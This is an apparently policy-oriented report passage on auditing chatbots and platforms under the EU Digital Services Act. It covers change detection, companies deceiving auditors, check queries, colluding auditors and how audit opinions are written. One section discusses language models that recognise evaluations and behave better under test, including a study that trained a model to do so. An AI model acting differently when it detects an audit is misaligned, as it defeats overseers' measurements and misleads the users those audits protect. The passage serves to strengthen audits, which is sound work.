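Detecting a change is easier than identifying a model because the auditor compares the system only with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. At GPT-4.1's price, this costs about 14 US cents per endpoint per year. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't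 reply and two wouldn't give details.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a version that needs only text, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large gateway returned these probabilities. They look for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words, because even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. If a model has answered a prompt "yes" and "no" equally often, three replies in a row have a 25% chance of being identical even if the model hasn't changed. The chance of this happening with all of five such prompts on one day is about one in a thousand. In 23 days they found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints, including Together AI's switch of Mistral models.

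Both methods are so sensitive that many alerts will have no legal importance. They can also miss changes that don't affect the first word of an answer, such as a change that makes answers shorter. Because they work through an API, they may not detect a new filter in the public app. An alert should lead first to a test of the audit criterion, before any new audit.

To decide when a change calls for a new audit before the next yearly one, the auditor and the company could agree on a routine like this:

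1. During the audit, the auditor records the model's version and fingerprint, the hidden instructions, the filters and the settings, and saves reference replies for the change test.
2. The auditor runs the change test every day, and asks a fixed set of a few hundred questions in the public app every week.
3. If a difference lasts four days, or the company's change log shows a relevant change, the company has five working days to explain it.
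4. The auditor then draws 1,000 new questions in the same way as in the audit. Ten or more violations mean that the auditor repeats the full test for every criterion the change could affect.
5. The auditor skips the short test and repeats the full one if the company has replaced the underlying model, weakened a safeguard, added a function such as image generation, or failed to explain a lasting change.

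The threshold of ten violations suits a chatbot that had a violation rate of 0.5% in the audit and has to stay below 1%. If its rate hasn't changed, it has about a 3% chance of triggering a full test. If the rate has risen to 1.5%, the chance is about 93%. At exactly 1%, the chance is only slightly over half, so a chatbot with nine violations keeps its old result until the next audit, but the short test isn't enough to give it a new one. The short test also covers only ordinary questions. Step five is stricter about models and safeguards because a little further training can undo a model's resistance to hostile prompts without affecting how it answers a question about polling dates.

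## Guarding against a company that behaves differently under audit

The change tests in the last section can catch a company that alters its system for everyone, but they may miss one that recognises the auditor and treats only the auditor differently. Such a company could use a compliant model to answer the audit set and its usual model for everyone else. The violation rate the auditor measured would then not apply to other users.

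A company can also clean up only what it expects the auditor to look at. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes how Meta did this in Japan, where regulators were searching its public Ad Library for scam ads. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were using, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually they found none for four days in a row.

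Meta says this wasn't misleading, because it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Even if it did, the searches no longer showed how common scams were. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' keyword searches find 500 of them. If the company deletes only those 500, the same searches will find no scams, even though 9,500 are still on the platform.

### Why one source of answers is not enough

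*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) states the problem formally. One model answers the auditor through an audit API, and a different model may answer users. The auditor wants to know whether the model that serves users meets the audit criterion, but can only measure the one behind the audit API.

The proof assumes that the company knows the auditor's questions and the criterion. If the model that users get would pass, the company has no reason to cheat. If it would fail, the company looks for a set of answers that would pass. Such a set must exist for any useful audit, because otherwise every company would fail, however good its system. The company sends those answers to the auditor and keeps them consistent with one another, so they look just like a compliant system's answers. Asking more questions doesn't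 help, because the company can answer those in the same way, so the audit certifies only the interface that the auditor queries.

The remedy is a second source of data that the company doesn't control, such as the public app used from ordinary accounts. The two sources don't have to match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would disagree if the company were honest.

Suppose an auditor puts the same 200 questions to the audit API and the public app, and grades each answer as acceptable or not. Even at an honest company, chance and grading errors would make the two grades differ for 5% of the questions, or about ten. The auditor raises an alarm if 16 or more grades differ, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. If the company has doctored 5% of the API answers, about 19 grades will differ on average, and the auditor will detect the manipulation about 80% of the time. If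 it has doctored only 2%, the chance of detection falls to about 29%.

That is a serious weakness in audits of chatbots, because a company whose chatbot gets 2% of questions wrong has to change only those answers to look perfect. The auditor would then do better to measure the violation rate in the public app and use the API only for additional queries.

The method works better on large manipulations than on small ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a company whose model predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men, when the minimum was 80%. To pass, the company had to change about a third of the women's negative results. The auditor's second source didn't record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names, with 94.2% accuracy. The auditor set aside 127 of 750 queries for the comparison and detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

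The company must not supply the estimate of how often honest sources disagree. If it persuaded the auditor in the chatbot example that 10% was normal, the alarm threshold would rise to 28 differences, and the chance of detecting 5% doctoring would fall from 80% to about 3%. Disagreement between sources doesn't by itself prove deception. Researchers found large discrepancies between TikTok's API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections, but a faulty API could have caused them. The auditor should report non-compliance and manipulation as separate findings, because they call for different legal responses.

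### What a company could change after the audit

Manipulation-proof auditing deals with a company that answers honestly during the audit and changes its model afterwards. It assumes that the company has to keep giving the same answers to the audited questions, because the auditor could ask them again. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines how much the company could still change its model without changing those answers.

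The auditor considers every model the company could be using that agrees with all the answers given so far, and compares how equally these models treat two groups of people. If the largest difference between any two models on this measure is small, the company can't gain much by switching between them, and the audit is manipulation-proof.

A simple model gives a company little room to behave differently outside the audit. Suppose a lender accepts everyone above a certain income. If the auditor learns that it rejects an applicant with €30,000 and accepts one with €31,000, the lender can change only its decisions for incomes between those two without contradicting those results.

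The opposite case is a model flexible enough to give any answer to any question. Suppose a lender has 1,000 possible applicants from each of two groups. The auditor asks about 100 from each, and the lender accepts 50 from each. After the audit, the lender could accept the other 900 from the first group and reject the other 900 from the second without changing any audited answer. The acceptance rates would then be 95% and 5%. The lender could also do the reverse, so the gap could be anywhere from 90 points in favor of the first group to 90 points in favor of the second.

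For such models, Godinot and colleagues prove that no method of choosing questions gives more protection than random sampling, because an auditor cannot use one answer to predict the next. They extend the result to models that can fit any audit set and still perform well elsewhere, as many large models can. In tests on three datasets, models that could fit more patterns were easier to manipulate.

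The proofs concern systems that answer yes or no, but the problem is probably worse for chatbots, which are extremely flexible. The auditor can't require a chatbot to repeat its earlier answers exactly, because it may answer the same question differently even when the company is honest. These are worst cases, though. A lender that rejected almost everyone in one group would soon attract complaints, and random sampling still gives a good estimate for the model under test.

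### What the auditor already knows

An auditor who knows roughly what honest answers look like can sometimes spot doctored ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) gives the auditor a set of cases with known correct answers. A company that changes answers to appear fair usually makes some of them less accurate, so the auditor checks both whether the answers are fair and whether they contain more errors than a good model would make.

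The auditor has to keep the collection private. If the company knew what was in it, it could look for answers that pass both tests, and such answers must exist under the auditor's assumptions.

Even with a private collection, the company can hide some unfairness. Suppose the auditor accepts error rates up to 15% because the best known models do about that well, and the company's model has an error rate of 12%. On 1,000 cases, the company can then change at least 30 answers without raising suspicion. In the experiments, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The amount they could hide fell to zero as the auditor used more cases for one easy task, recognising whether people in photographs are smiling, but for the other tasks shown, they could still hide some unfairness even with 5,000 cases.

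This method won't help with questions such as polling dates, where correcting the answers makes the chatbot better rather than worse. For those questions, the auditor needs to know what answers the public product gives.

### Check queries

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how few answers a company has to change to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor tests whether a moderation system treats two groups alike, using 200 posts about each, and allows a gap of ten percentage points. The system removes 110 posts about the first group (55%) and 88 about the second (44%), so it fails with a gap of 11 points. If the company changes two of the 400 answers, so that two posts about the first group stay up, that group's removal rate falls to 54% and the system passes.

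The auditor can guard against this with check queries, which are questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, for instance from asking the public product. If the company changes the answer to one of them, the auditor notices. The chance of noticing is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of queries, m is the number of answers the company changes, k is the number of check queries, and q is the chance that the company can't tell a check query from the others. With m = 2, n = 400 and q = 1, each check has a 0.5% chance of catching a change. Twenty checks have about a 10% chance of catching at least one change, and 200 have about a 63% chance. If the company can recognise half of the checks, the chance with 200 checks falls to 39%.

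The formula treats the checks as independent draws. If exactly 200 of the 400 queries are checks and the company changes two answers at random, the chance of catching at least one change is actually 75%. Either way, the auditor needs to know the true answers to half the audit set to catch two changes reliably.

To hide a chatbot's violations from an audit, the company has to change the bad answers. An auditor who is counting violations will be much better at detecting this if the test includes questions that the public app gets wrong almost every time. If the app gives the wrong postal-voting deadline in 19 of 20 tries and the audit API gives the right one in all 20, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor should put the question to both on the same day, since the company may otherwise have corrected the error between the two tests.

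### Hiding the audit set from the company

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues also propose a protocol, called R²esPIR, that hides which answers the auditor uses:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate questions, say 2,000.
2. The company answers all of them, stores the answers, and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the stored answers so that it can't change them later.
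3. The auditor picks 400 of the questions at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor calculates the result from the 400 answers, including any check queries.

The third step uses private information retrieval. In essence, the auditor sends a list of encrypted numbers, with a one in the position of the wanted answer and zeros everywhere else. The company multiplies each stored answer by the number in its position and adds up the results, but it can't read the numbers or the results. When the auditor decrypts the total, only the wanted answer is left, so the auditor learns nothing about the others. The company doesn't learn which answer the auditor took.

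Since the company doesn't know which 400 answers matter, it has to change many more to be confident of passing. In the moderation example, the paper's formula shows that changing 220 of the 2,000 answers is enough for a 95% chance of passing, but an ordinary sampling calculation suggests that about 85 would be enough. Even then, 20 check queries would catch at least one of the 85 changes about 58% of the time, compared with 10% for the two changes in an open audit.

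The researchers simulated a company that hides half of its unfairness. The table shows three of the seven comparisons, with 50 check queries that the company recognises 20% of the time.

| Task and groups compared | Changes in an open audit | Changes with hidden queries | Detected in an open audit | Detected with hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
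| Predicting credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Detecting hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol did little in the hate speech case because the disparity was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data. An auditor should therefore sample groups in roughly equal numbers.

The cryptography takes little computing time. Retrieving one answer takes about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte database and 0.12 seconds from a one-gibibyte database, so retrieving 400 answers from the larger one takes about 47 seconds, not counting the set-up. The main burden is that the company has to answer five times as many questions as the auditor uses. The tests used yes-or-no answers, and a chatbot's full replies would take more space and time.

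The protocol has a bigger weakness for chatbots. The company knows all 2,000 candidate questions and could answer every one from a compliant model. Hiding which questions the auditor selects stops the company from patching a few answers but not from replacing the whole system, so the auditor still depends on the check queries. Encrypting the questions would fix this weakness, but running a large model on encrypted questions still takes too much computation for most purposes.

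### Practical safeguards

The simplest protection is to mix the audit queries with ordinary traffic. An auditor who sends 3,000 questions in an afternoon from the audit firm's account is easy to recognise. If the auditor spreads the same questions over 60 ordinary accounts for a year, each account sends about one a week. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for detecting covert model changes, relies on the same precaution and assumes the company can't tell the auditor's requests from other people's. That assumption may fail if the accounts share an address or a payment card, or if the questions are too neat. The audit contract should permit test accounts without requiring the auditor to list them. The auditor could deposit the list with a third party in case the company later disputes the results.

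**Delayed disclosure** of the test questions keeps the company from preparing for them. According to Interaksyon, Meta built a "vast keyword list by country" to imitate regulators' searches, which it could do partly because the regulators were using Meta's own search tool. But the company eventually needs to see the failures to fix them, so a good compromise is to disclose only half. Suppose the auditor finds 60 wrong answers and reveals 30. If a month later the company has corrected 29 of the disclosed answers but only four of the undisclosed ones, it has patched the examples without fixing the underlying problem.

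**Donated user data** show what the product did before anyone knew which conversations an auditor would examine. The auditor should prefer recordings made on the user's own device, because an export requested from the company still comes from the company. There may be too few donors to reveal a rare violation, but a mismatch between their recordings and the company's logs would be hard for the company to explain.

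**Whistleblower channels** can reveal intent, which is hard to establish from outside. The public learned of Meta's search clean-up only because Reuters obtained internal documents. An auditor can offer staff a confidential contact and ask engineers whether any code treats certain accounts, addresses or questions differently. But such evidence often comes late, and a lack of reports doesn't show that the company behaves the same way when it isn't being audited.

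**Penalties** matter most where detection is unlikely. If a company saves 50 million euros by cheating and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed 500 million euros to make honesty cheaper on average. Meta's conduct in Taiwan suggests that large enough penalties work. The government threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company hurried to verify its advertisers. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, although Meta's own experiments showed its systems sending blocked ads to users in other countries. The threatened fines were for the scam ads, not for deceiving an auditor. Deception would need a separate penalty, because otherwise a company that would fail an honest audit would have nothing to lose by cheating.

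### Auditors who collude with the company

All these safeguards fail if the auditor tells the company which questions and accounts to watch for. Using several auditors helps, but then one of them may submit false results.

In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated a joint audit in which 20 honest auditors pooled their counts without showing one another their questions. The model flagged comments about Muslims as toxic 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. Two extra auditors who worked for the company reported enough invented harmless comments about Muslims to make the model pass. The honest auditors couldn't simply discard unusual reports, because an honest auditor with an unusual set of comments would also stand out.

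The proposed defence, Auditopus, divides the audit into rounds and limits how many queries each auditor can contribute per round. Each honest auditor then compares every other auditor's new figures with that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor, who samples from a fixed set of questions, should get similar figures each time, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out the honest results. Reports that don't fit an auditor's history count for less. In the simulations, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models just outside the fairness limit were harder to catch.

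The defence assumes that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate, which seems optimistic if the same company is paying them. It also needs many auditors, but a DSA audit usually has one firm, which the company pays. More realistically, a second firm or the regulator could repeat a random part of the audit with new questions. Within the audit firm, only the few people who run the tests should know the full audit set.

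### When the model itself notices the test

A model may also behave differently under audit without anyone at the company intending it. Language models can often detect that a conversation is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Mixing audit queries with ordinary traffic doesn't fully solve this problem, because the wording of a question can reveal that it is a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell test conversations from real use, using 746 conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each company's family of models, the newest did best, so later models are probably better still.

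Developers' system cards, their published reports on testing new models, describe the same problem. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the model mentioned being tested in 20% of tests early in training and 80% by the end. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

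A model that recognises tests can weaken an audit in much the same way as a dishonest company does. Suppose a chatbot breaks the criterion in 0.2% of answers when it recognises a test and 2% when it doesn't. If it recognises 60% of the auditor's questions as tests, the auditor measures a violation rate of 0.92%, and the chatbot appears to meet a 1% limit. If it mistakes only 5% of users' questions for tests, users see a rate of 1.91%. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The audit can also overstate the rate, because a model may act recklessly when it treats the situation as a simulation with no real consequences.

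Models don't always behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

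The easiest way to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested is to search its written reasoning for remarks about tests. This gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may only have mentioned them less often. METR (2026) warned in its June assessment of the same model that a sharp fall in bad behaviour in future models could be a reason for more concern, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

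An auditor can also measure how recognisable the audit set is by mixing audit conversations with real ones and asking the model to tell which are which. Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with other models, so the auditor should use real conversations that the audited model itself took part in. If the model can still tell them apart, the auditor should replace the most recognisable prompts, preferably with questions from the company's logs. Ordinary questions about voter registration will probably pass this check more easily than an elaborate scenario written to provoke a failure.

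The most direct check requires access to the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes research from 2025 in which a team trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When the team adjusted the model's internal activations, the model behaved during the test as it did with real users. An auditor could ask the company to run part of the audit set with and without such an adjustment. If the adjustment raises the violation rate from 0.9% to 2%, for example, the first figure probably understates how often real users get violations. But the adjustment may also affect other behaviour, so the auditor should first confirm that it doesn't change the answers to real users' questions.

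## Writing the audit opinion

After the tests, the auditor has a measured violation rate, some evidence about which model gave the answers, and often a list of requests the company refused. The auditor must then reach a conclusion in one of the few forms the law allows. Even a careful audit can mislead readers if the auditor claims more than the tests showed.

### The three conclusions

Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, the auditor gives a separate conclusion on each duty. The conclusion is "positive" if the company complied and "negative" if it didn't. It is "positive with comments" if the company complied but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that wouldn't change the conclusion. According to the preamble, these comments shouldn't concern compliance itself.

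The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if even one conclusion is negative. This rule is strict when an audit covers many duties, and X's audit in 2024 covered nearly 80. If an auditor had a 2% chance of wrongly failing a company on each of 80 duties, and the mistakes were independent, a fully compliant company would get a negative opinion about four times in five. The individual conclusions are therefore more informative than the overall opinion.

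An auditor can easily misuse "positive with comments" as a mild failing grade. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024), the first DSA audit of X, found that X had finished its first risk assessment late and was "non-compliant with this obligation during the Audit Period". FTI still concluded "positive with comments", partly because it saw no sign that the delay would recur. A negative conclusion with a note that the breach was brief would have fitted the regulation better.

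When an auditor can't tell whether the company complied, the report must explain why the auditor couldn't reach the required level of assurance. Accountants call this a disclaimer of opinion, and the regulation has no fourth grade for it. Read literally, the rule for the overall opinion ignores disclaimers. A company with 70 positive conclusions, one "positive with comments" and seven disclaimers could get "positive with comments" overall, even if the disclaimers covered every duty on systemic risk.

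### Reasonable and limited assurance

All three conclusions require reasonable assurance. The regulation asks for a high level of assurance, but FTI Consulting used a looser definition, "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits. An auditor could use that definition to justify thin evidence whenever better evidence would be expensive.

ISAE 3000, the standard used for most of the first DSA audits, allows limited assurance as well as reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of error. An auditor with reasonable assurance writes that the company complied in all material respects, while one with limited assurance writes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest otherwise, which may be because they checked very little. The DSA regulation doesn't provide for limited assurance, so an auditor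 who can support only the weaker statement can't give a positive conclusion.

"No violation found in this sample" is even weaker, because it covers only the answers the auditor checked. An auditor could truthfully write it after checking only 25 answers.

A 95% confidence limit isn't the same as reasonable assurance, because it accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for lenient grading, unrealistic questions or a substituted model.

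An inconclusive result also rules out a positive conclusion. If an auditor finds 30 false answers in 3,000 and the limit is 1%, "positive with comments" would be wrong because it would mean the chatbot complied, which that result doesn't show.

### The end of the voting audit

Suppose an auditor has tested a chatbot's German answers to voters in Germany against the 1% limit on materially false answers to ordinary questions about how to vote. Each month, the auditor asked the public app 250 new questions from ordinary accounts. Volunteers wrote the questions because the company refused to provide its logs. Two reviewers checked every answer against the election authority's rules. At the end of the tenth month, the daily change test detected a lasting change in the system, which the company didn't explain.

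| Period | Questions | False answers | Measured rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten months | 2,500 | 9 | 0.36% | 0.63% |
| Last two months | 500 | 3 | 0.60% | 1.5% |
| Whole year | 3,000 | 12 | 0.40% | 0.65% |

The chatbot also refused to answer 150 of the questions. The upper limit for the whole year is below 1%, but the year may combine two different systems. The auditor could defend this opinion:

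> In the first ten months, fewer than 1% of answers to questions like those in the test were materially false, with 95% confidence. For the last two months, the auditor cannot say whether the error rate was below 1%, because the system changed, the company did not explain how, and 500 questions are too few to tell. The chatbot refused 5% of all questions. The company did not provide its logs, so the test questions may differ from those that voters ask. The auditor tested only German and did not try to make the chatbot fail. The auditor therefore gives no conclusion on whether the company's measures against election risks comply with Article 35(1).

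This one overstates the same results:

> The auditor asked the chatbot 3,000 questions and found it 99.6% accurate. The company provides voters with reliable information and complies with Article 35(1). The audit conclusion is positive.

The second opinion counts the 150 refusals as accurate answers. Without them, the chatbot answered 94.6% of the questions acceptably. The opinion also generalizes from German to every language, and from one scenario to all the risks that Article 35 covers. Readers could not tell from it that the system changed before the year ended.

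The auditor could have improved the evidence by asking 3,000 new questions after the change, but would still have needed the logs, tests in the other languages and more scenarios before giving a positive conclusion on election risks as a whole.

An auditor can overstate a failure too. FTI Consulting asked X several times for the documents supporting X's risk assessments and never got them. In the detailed part of its report, FTI gave "no conclusion" on whether X kept these documents, because it couldn't check. But in the summary, FTI wrote that X "does not preserve" them, which it hadn't established.

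### Disclaimers during an investigation

FTI had good reason for that disclaimer because X had withheld the evidence. Disclaimers on duties that the Commission is already investigating are more controversial. Holznagel found that in the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok.

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert connects this practice to a position paper by the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The coalition argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear professional or legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

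Holznagel doubts that such disclaimers have a legal basis. Article 37 of the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for duties under investigation. The company may black out sensitive passages in the published report, but that doesn't excuse the auditor from assessing them. Auditors would have a better case for a disclaimer if the company had refused to cooperate, but EY wrote that Meta had "cooperated fully".

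Holznagel has the stronger argument, because someone else might always hold contrary evidence and reasonable assurance doesn't require the auditor to have seen everything. The regulation also treats outside signs of risk as grounds for doubt, which require the auditor to run tests. Holznagel counts the opening of an investigation as such a sign, so it should lead to more testing. An auditor who worries about conflicting with the Commission's case can date the evidence and state that the audit doesn't prejudge that case, as FTI did in its audit of X.

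Disclaimers can also appear in the small print, where someone who read only the conclusions would miss them. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements by KPMG and Deloitte.

### How X changed its auditor

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risks. FTI still audited X's risk-management duties, and in August 2024 it gave negative conclusions on Article 34(2), which lists what a risk assessment must consider, and Article 35(1), which requires effective measures. No other auditor in the first round gave a negative conclusion on either article.

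FTI had good evidence on Article 34(2). In its assessment of illegal products, X named five risks and five controls without linking any control to a risk, then halved its estimate of the overall risk without explaining why. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X also leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk, although the posts that stay up can still do harm.

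The conclusion on Article 35(1) is less secure. FTI Consulting couldn't interview some of the experts it needed, and X had redacted some of the evidence. FTI reasoned that its conclusion had to be negative because it had no assurance that X knew how well its controls worked. But a lack of assurance normally justifies a disclaimer, and a negative conclusion needs evidence of a breach. FTI did have some evidence of this kind, such as X's reliance on users to state their own age.

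X replied formally in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). According to Albert, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management. It cited the investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the danger that the Commission would disagree with FTI. These are weak reasons for rejecting all the recommendations. Linking each control to a risk, for instance, would be useful whatever the Commission decided.

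X then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The timing suggests that X wanted a less critical auditor, but doesn't prove it. EU rules for some other audits require companies to change auditors periodically. BDO's audit didn't establish whether X had fixed the problems that FTI found.

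Replacing a negative conclusion with a disclaimer can also distort the industry's statistics, because the number of failures falls even if the company has changed nothing. KPMG (2025) found that every first-round report contained comments, a negative conclusion or a disclaimer. A year later, KPMG (2026) wrote that audit outcomes "steadily improve", which may partly reflect such replacements.

FTI made mistakes of its own. In December 2025 the Commission fined X for breaching three duties that FTI had examined. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* matches the breaches to articles of the DSA.

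| Duty | FTI's conclusion in 2024 | Commission's decision in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No deceptive design (Article 25) | Negative | Breach |
| Searchable archive of advertisements (Article 39) | Positive with comments | Breach |
| Researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Positive | Breach |

Even on deceptive design, FTI's summary criticised X's process for finding manipulative designs, while the Commission objected to the blue checkmark. X also used the audit in its defence, and the European Commission (2026) had to answer X's claim about the audit's conclusions on the advertisement archive in its decision.

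Auditors fear this kind of clash, but on researchers' access, FTI could have avoided it without secret evidence. FTI relied on a written statement from X, interviews and a look at some applications for access. It could also have read X's public terms of service, which banned automatic data collection.

FTI's audits of Pornhub show the benefit of keeping the same auditor. Scott and Jahangir report that the firm gave a negative conclusion on the protection of minors two years in a row, so readers can tell that the problem persisted. But these conclusions haven't led Pornhub to introduce site-wide age checks.

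### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Article 37, as Prighter reprints it, has three main safeguards. The audit firm may not sell the company related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, it may not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result.

The ban on contingent fees doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the client. If an audit costs two million euros a year and the auditor expects to keep the client for ten years, it has 20 million euros at stake, and the company can end the relationship after any unwelcome report. A ten-year limit guards against the auditor growing too comfortable with the client, but it doesn't stop the company from dismissing the auditor after one year. A fixed term of perhaps four years would help if the company needed the regulator's consent to end it early. Having the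 regulator appoint the auditor while the company still pays would go further, though the regulator would then have to defend its choice.

Rotating audit firms also has an advantage. The European Commission's rules require each audit to check how the company handled the previous one. A firm that did both audits has to explain how it stayed objective about its own work, while a new firm has less reason to defend the old report.

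An auditor who might be held liable for a careless positive conclusion has a reason to test thoroughly, but also a reason to disclaim an opinion on whatever is difficult to assess. A regulator could counter the second incentive by penalising disclaimers that lack a good reason and protecting auditors who reach a wrong conclusion after careful work.

Professional standards are useful but don't guarantee good work. FTI followed standards for information-systems audits instead of ISAE 3000, and wrote that it has no single quality management system. BDO belongs to the established accounting profession, but Albert notes that a UK regulator fined it £6.5 million in late 2025 for faking audit evidence, in a case unrelated to X or the DSA.

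### Independence at frontier AI companies

The signatories of the White House Accord must hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, and they face the same question of whom to trust. Anthropic's proposal to host evaluators inside AI companies would give them good access, but Krywko reports strong objections. Maurice Chiodo fears that evaluators who get a desk and join the staff for drinks will struggle to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

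Other critics object to the evaluators themselves. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Some evaluators, including people at METR, have also drawn criticism for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that it takes no money from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

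An evaluator who is friends with a company's staff could be too lenient, and one who already strongly believes that AI is dangerous could be too harsh. Hosting several evaluators who can publish their disagreements, as the open letter of September 2026 demanded, would help with both problems. Excluding everyone with ties to the companies or the movement would leave few qualified people, because the field is small.

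Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. They would have the expertise and little reason to be lenient, but they would gain from finding fault with a competitor and seeing its secrets. Consultancies such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems, but for paying clients, which again raises the problem of who pays the auditor.

Another proposal is to grade the audits themselves. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could learn from the level how thoroughly the auditor could look, which they can't learn from a "positive" or "negative" opinion. The voting audit would rank low because the auditor had no logs and no explanation for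 the change. But a high level wouldn't make an auditor independent, since an audit firm with complete access can still be lenient.

### What happens after the opinion

The company has to send the audit report to the Commission and its national regulator without undue delay. If the auditor made recommendations, the company has one month to adopt an implementation report that sets out what it will do about each one and justifies any refusal. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) goes through the recommendations article by article, including the articles on risk assessment. With this format, the next auditor can easily check whether the company did what it promised.

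Audit recommendations aren't binding, as X showed, but the Commission can require compliance with an audit as part of a later settlement. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan*, an external auditor will assess X's changes in response to the infringements, and X must fully implement any recommendations. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered X's audit measures insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points.

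The Commission also has to establish a breach itself before it can impose a penalty. FTI failed X on its risk-management duties in August 2024. When Albert wrote, after the fine of December 2025, the Commission still hadn't decided whether X had broken those duties.

The European Commission's *Audit reports under Digital Services Act* explains that companies may remove information from the audit reports they publish only in exceptional cases, for instance if it is confidential or publishing it would make the service less secure. They should visibly black out the information instead of deleting it. They must also justify every redaction to the regulators, and an unjustified redaction can be a breach.

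Outsiders have little chance of seeing what a company has removed. In 2024 someone asked the European Commission for X's 2023 risk assessment, and the Commission refused. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to reconsider in *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025). The request also covered the parts X had censored in its published version. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Commission didn't follow the recommendation. The Ombudsman closed the case in May 2026 and can't force the Commission to release anything.

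The delegated regulation also requires auditors to attach their contract with the company and their test results. Its disclosure rules help only if auditors follow them properly. FTI Consulting gave no threshold under the heading for the audit criterion and materiality threshold, and instead listed the kinds of evidence it had collected, such as interviews and internal documents. Another auditor couldn't repeat the audit from that list.

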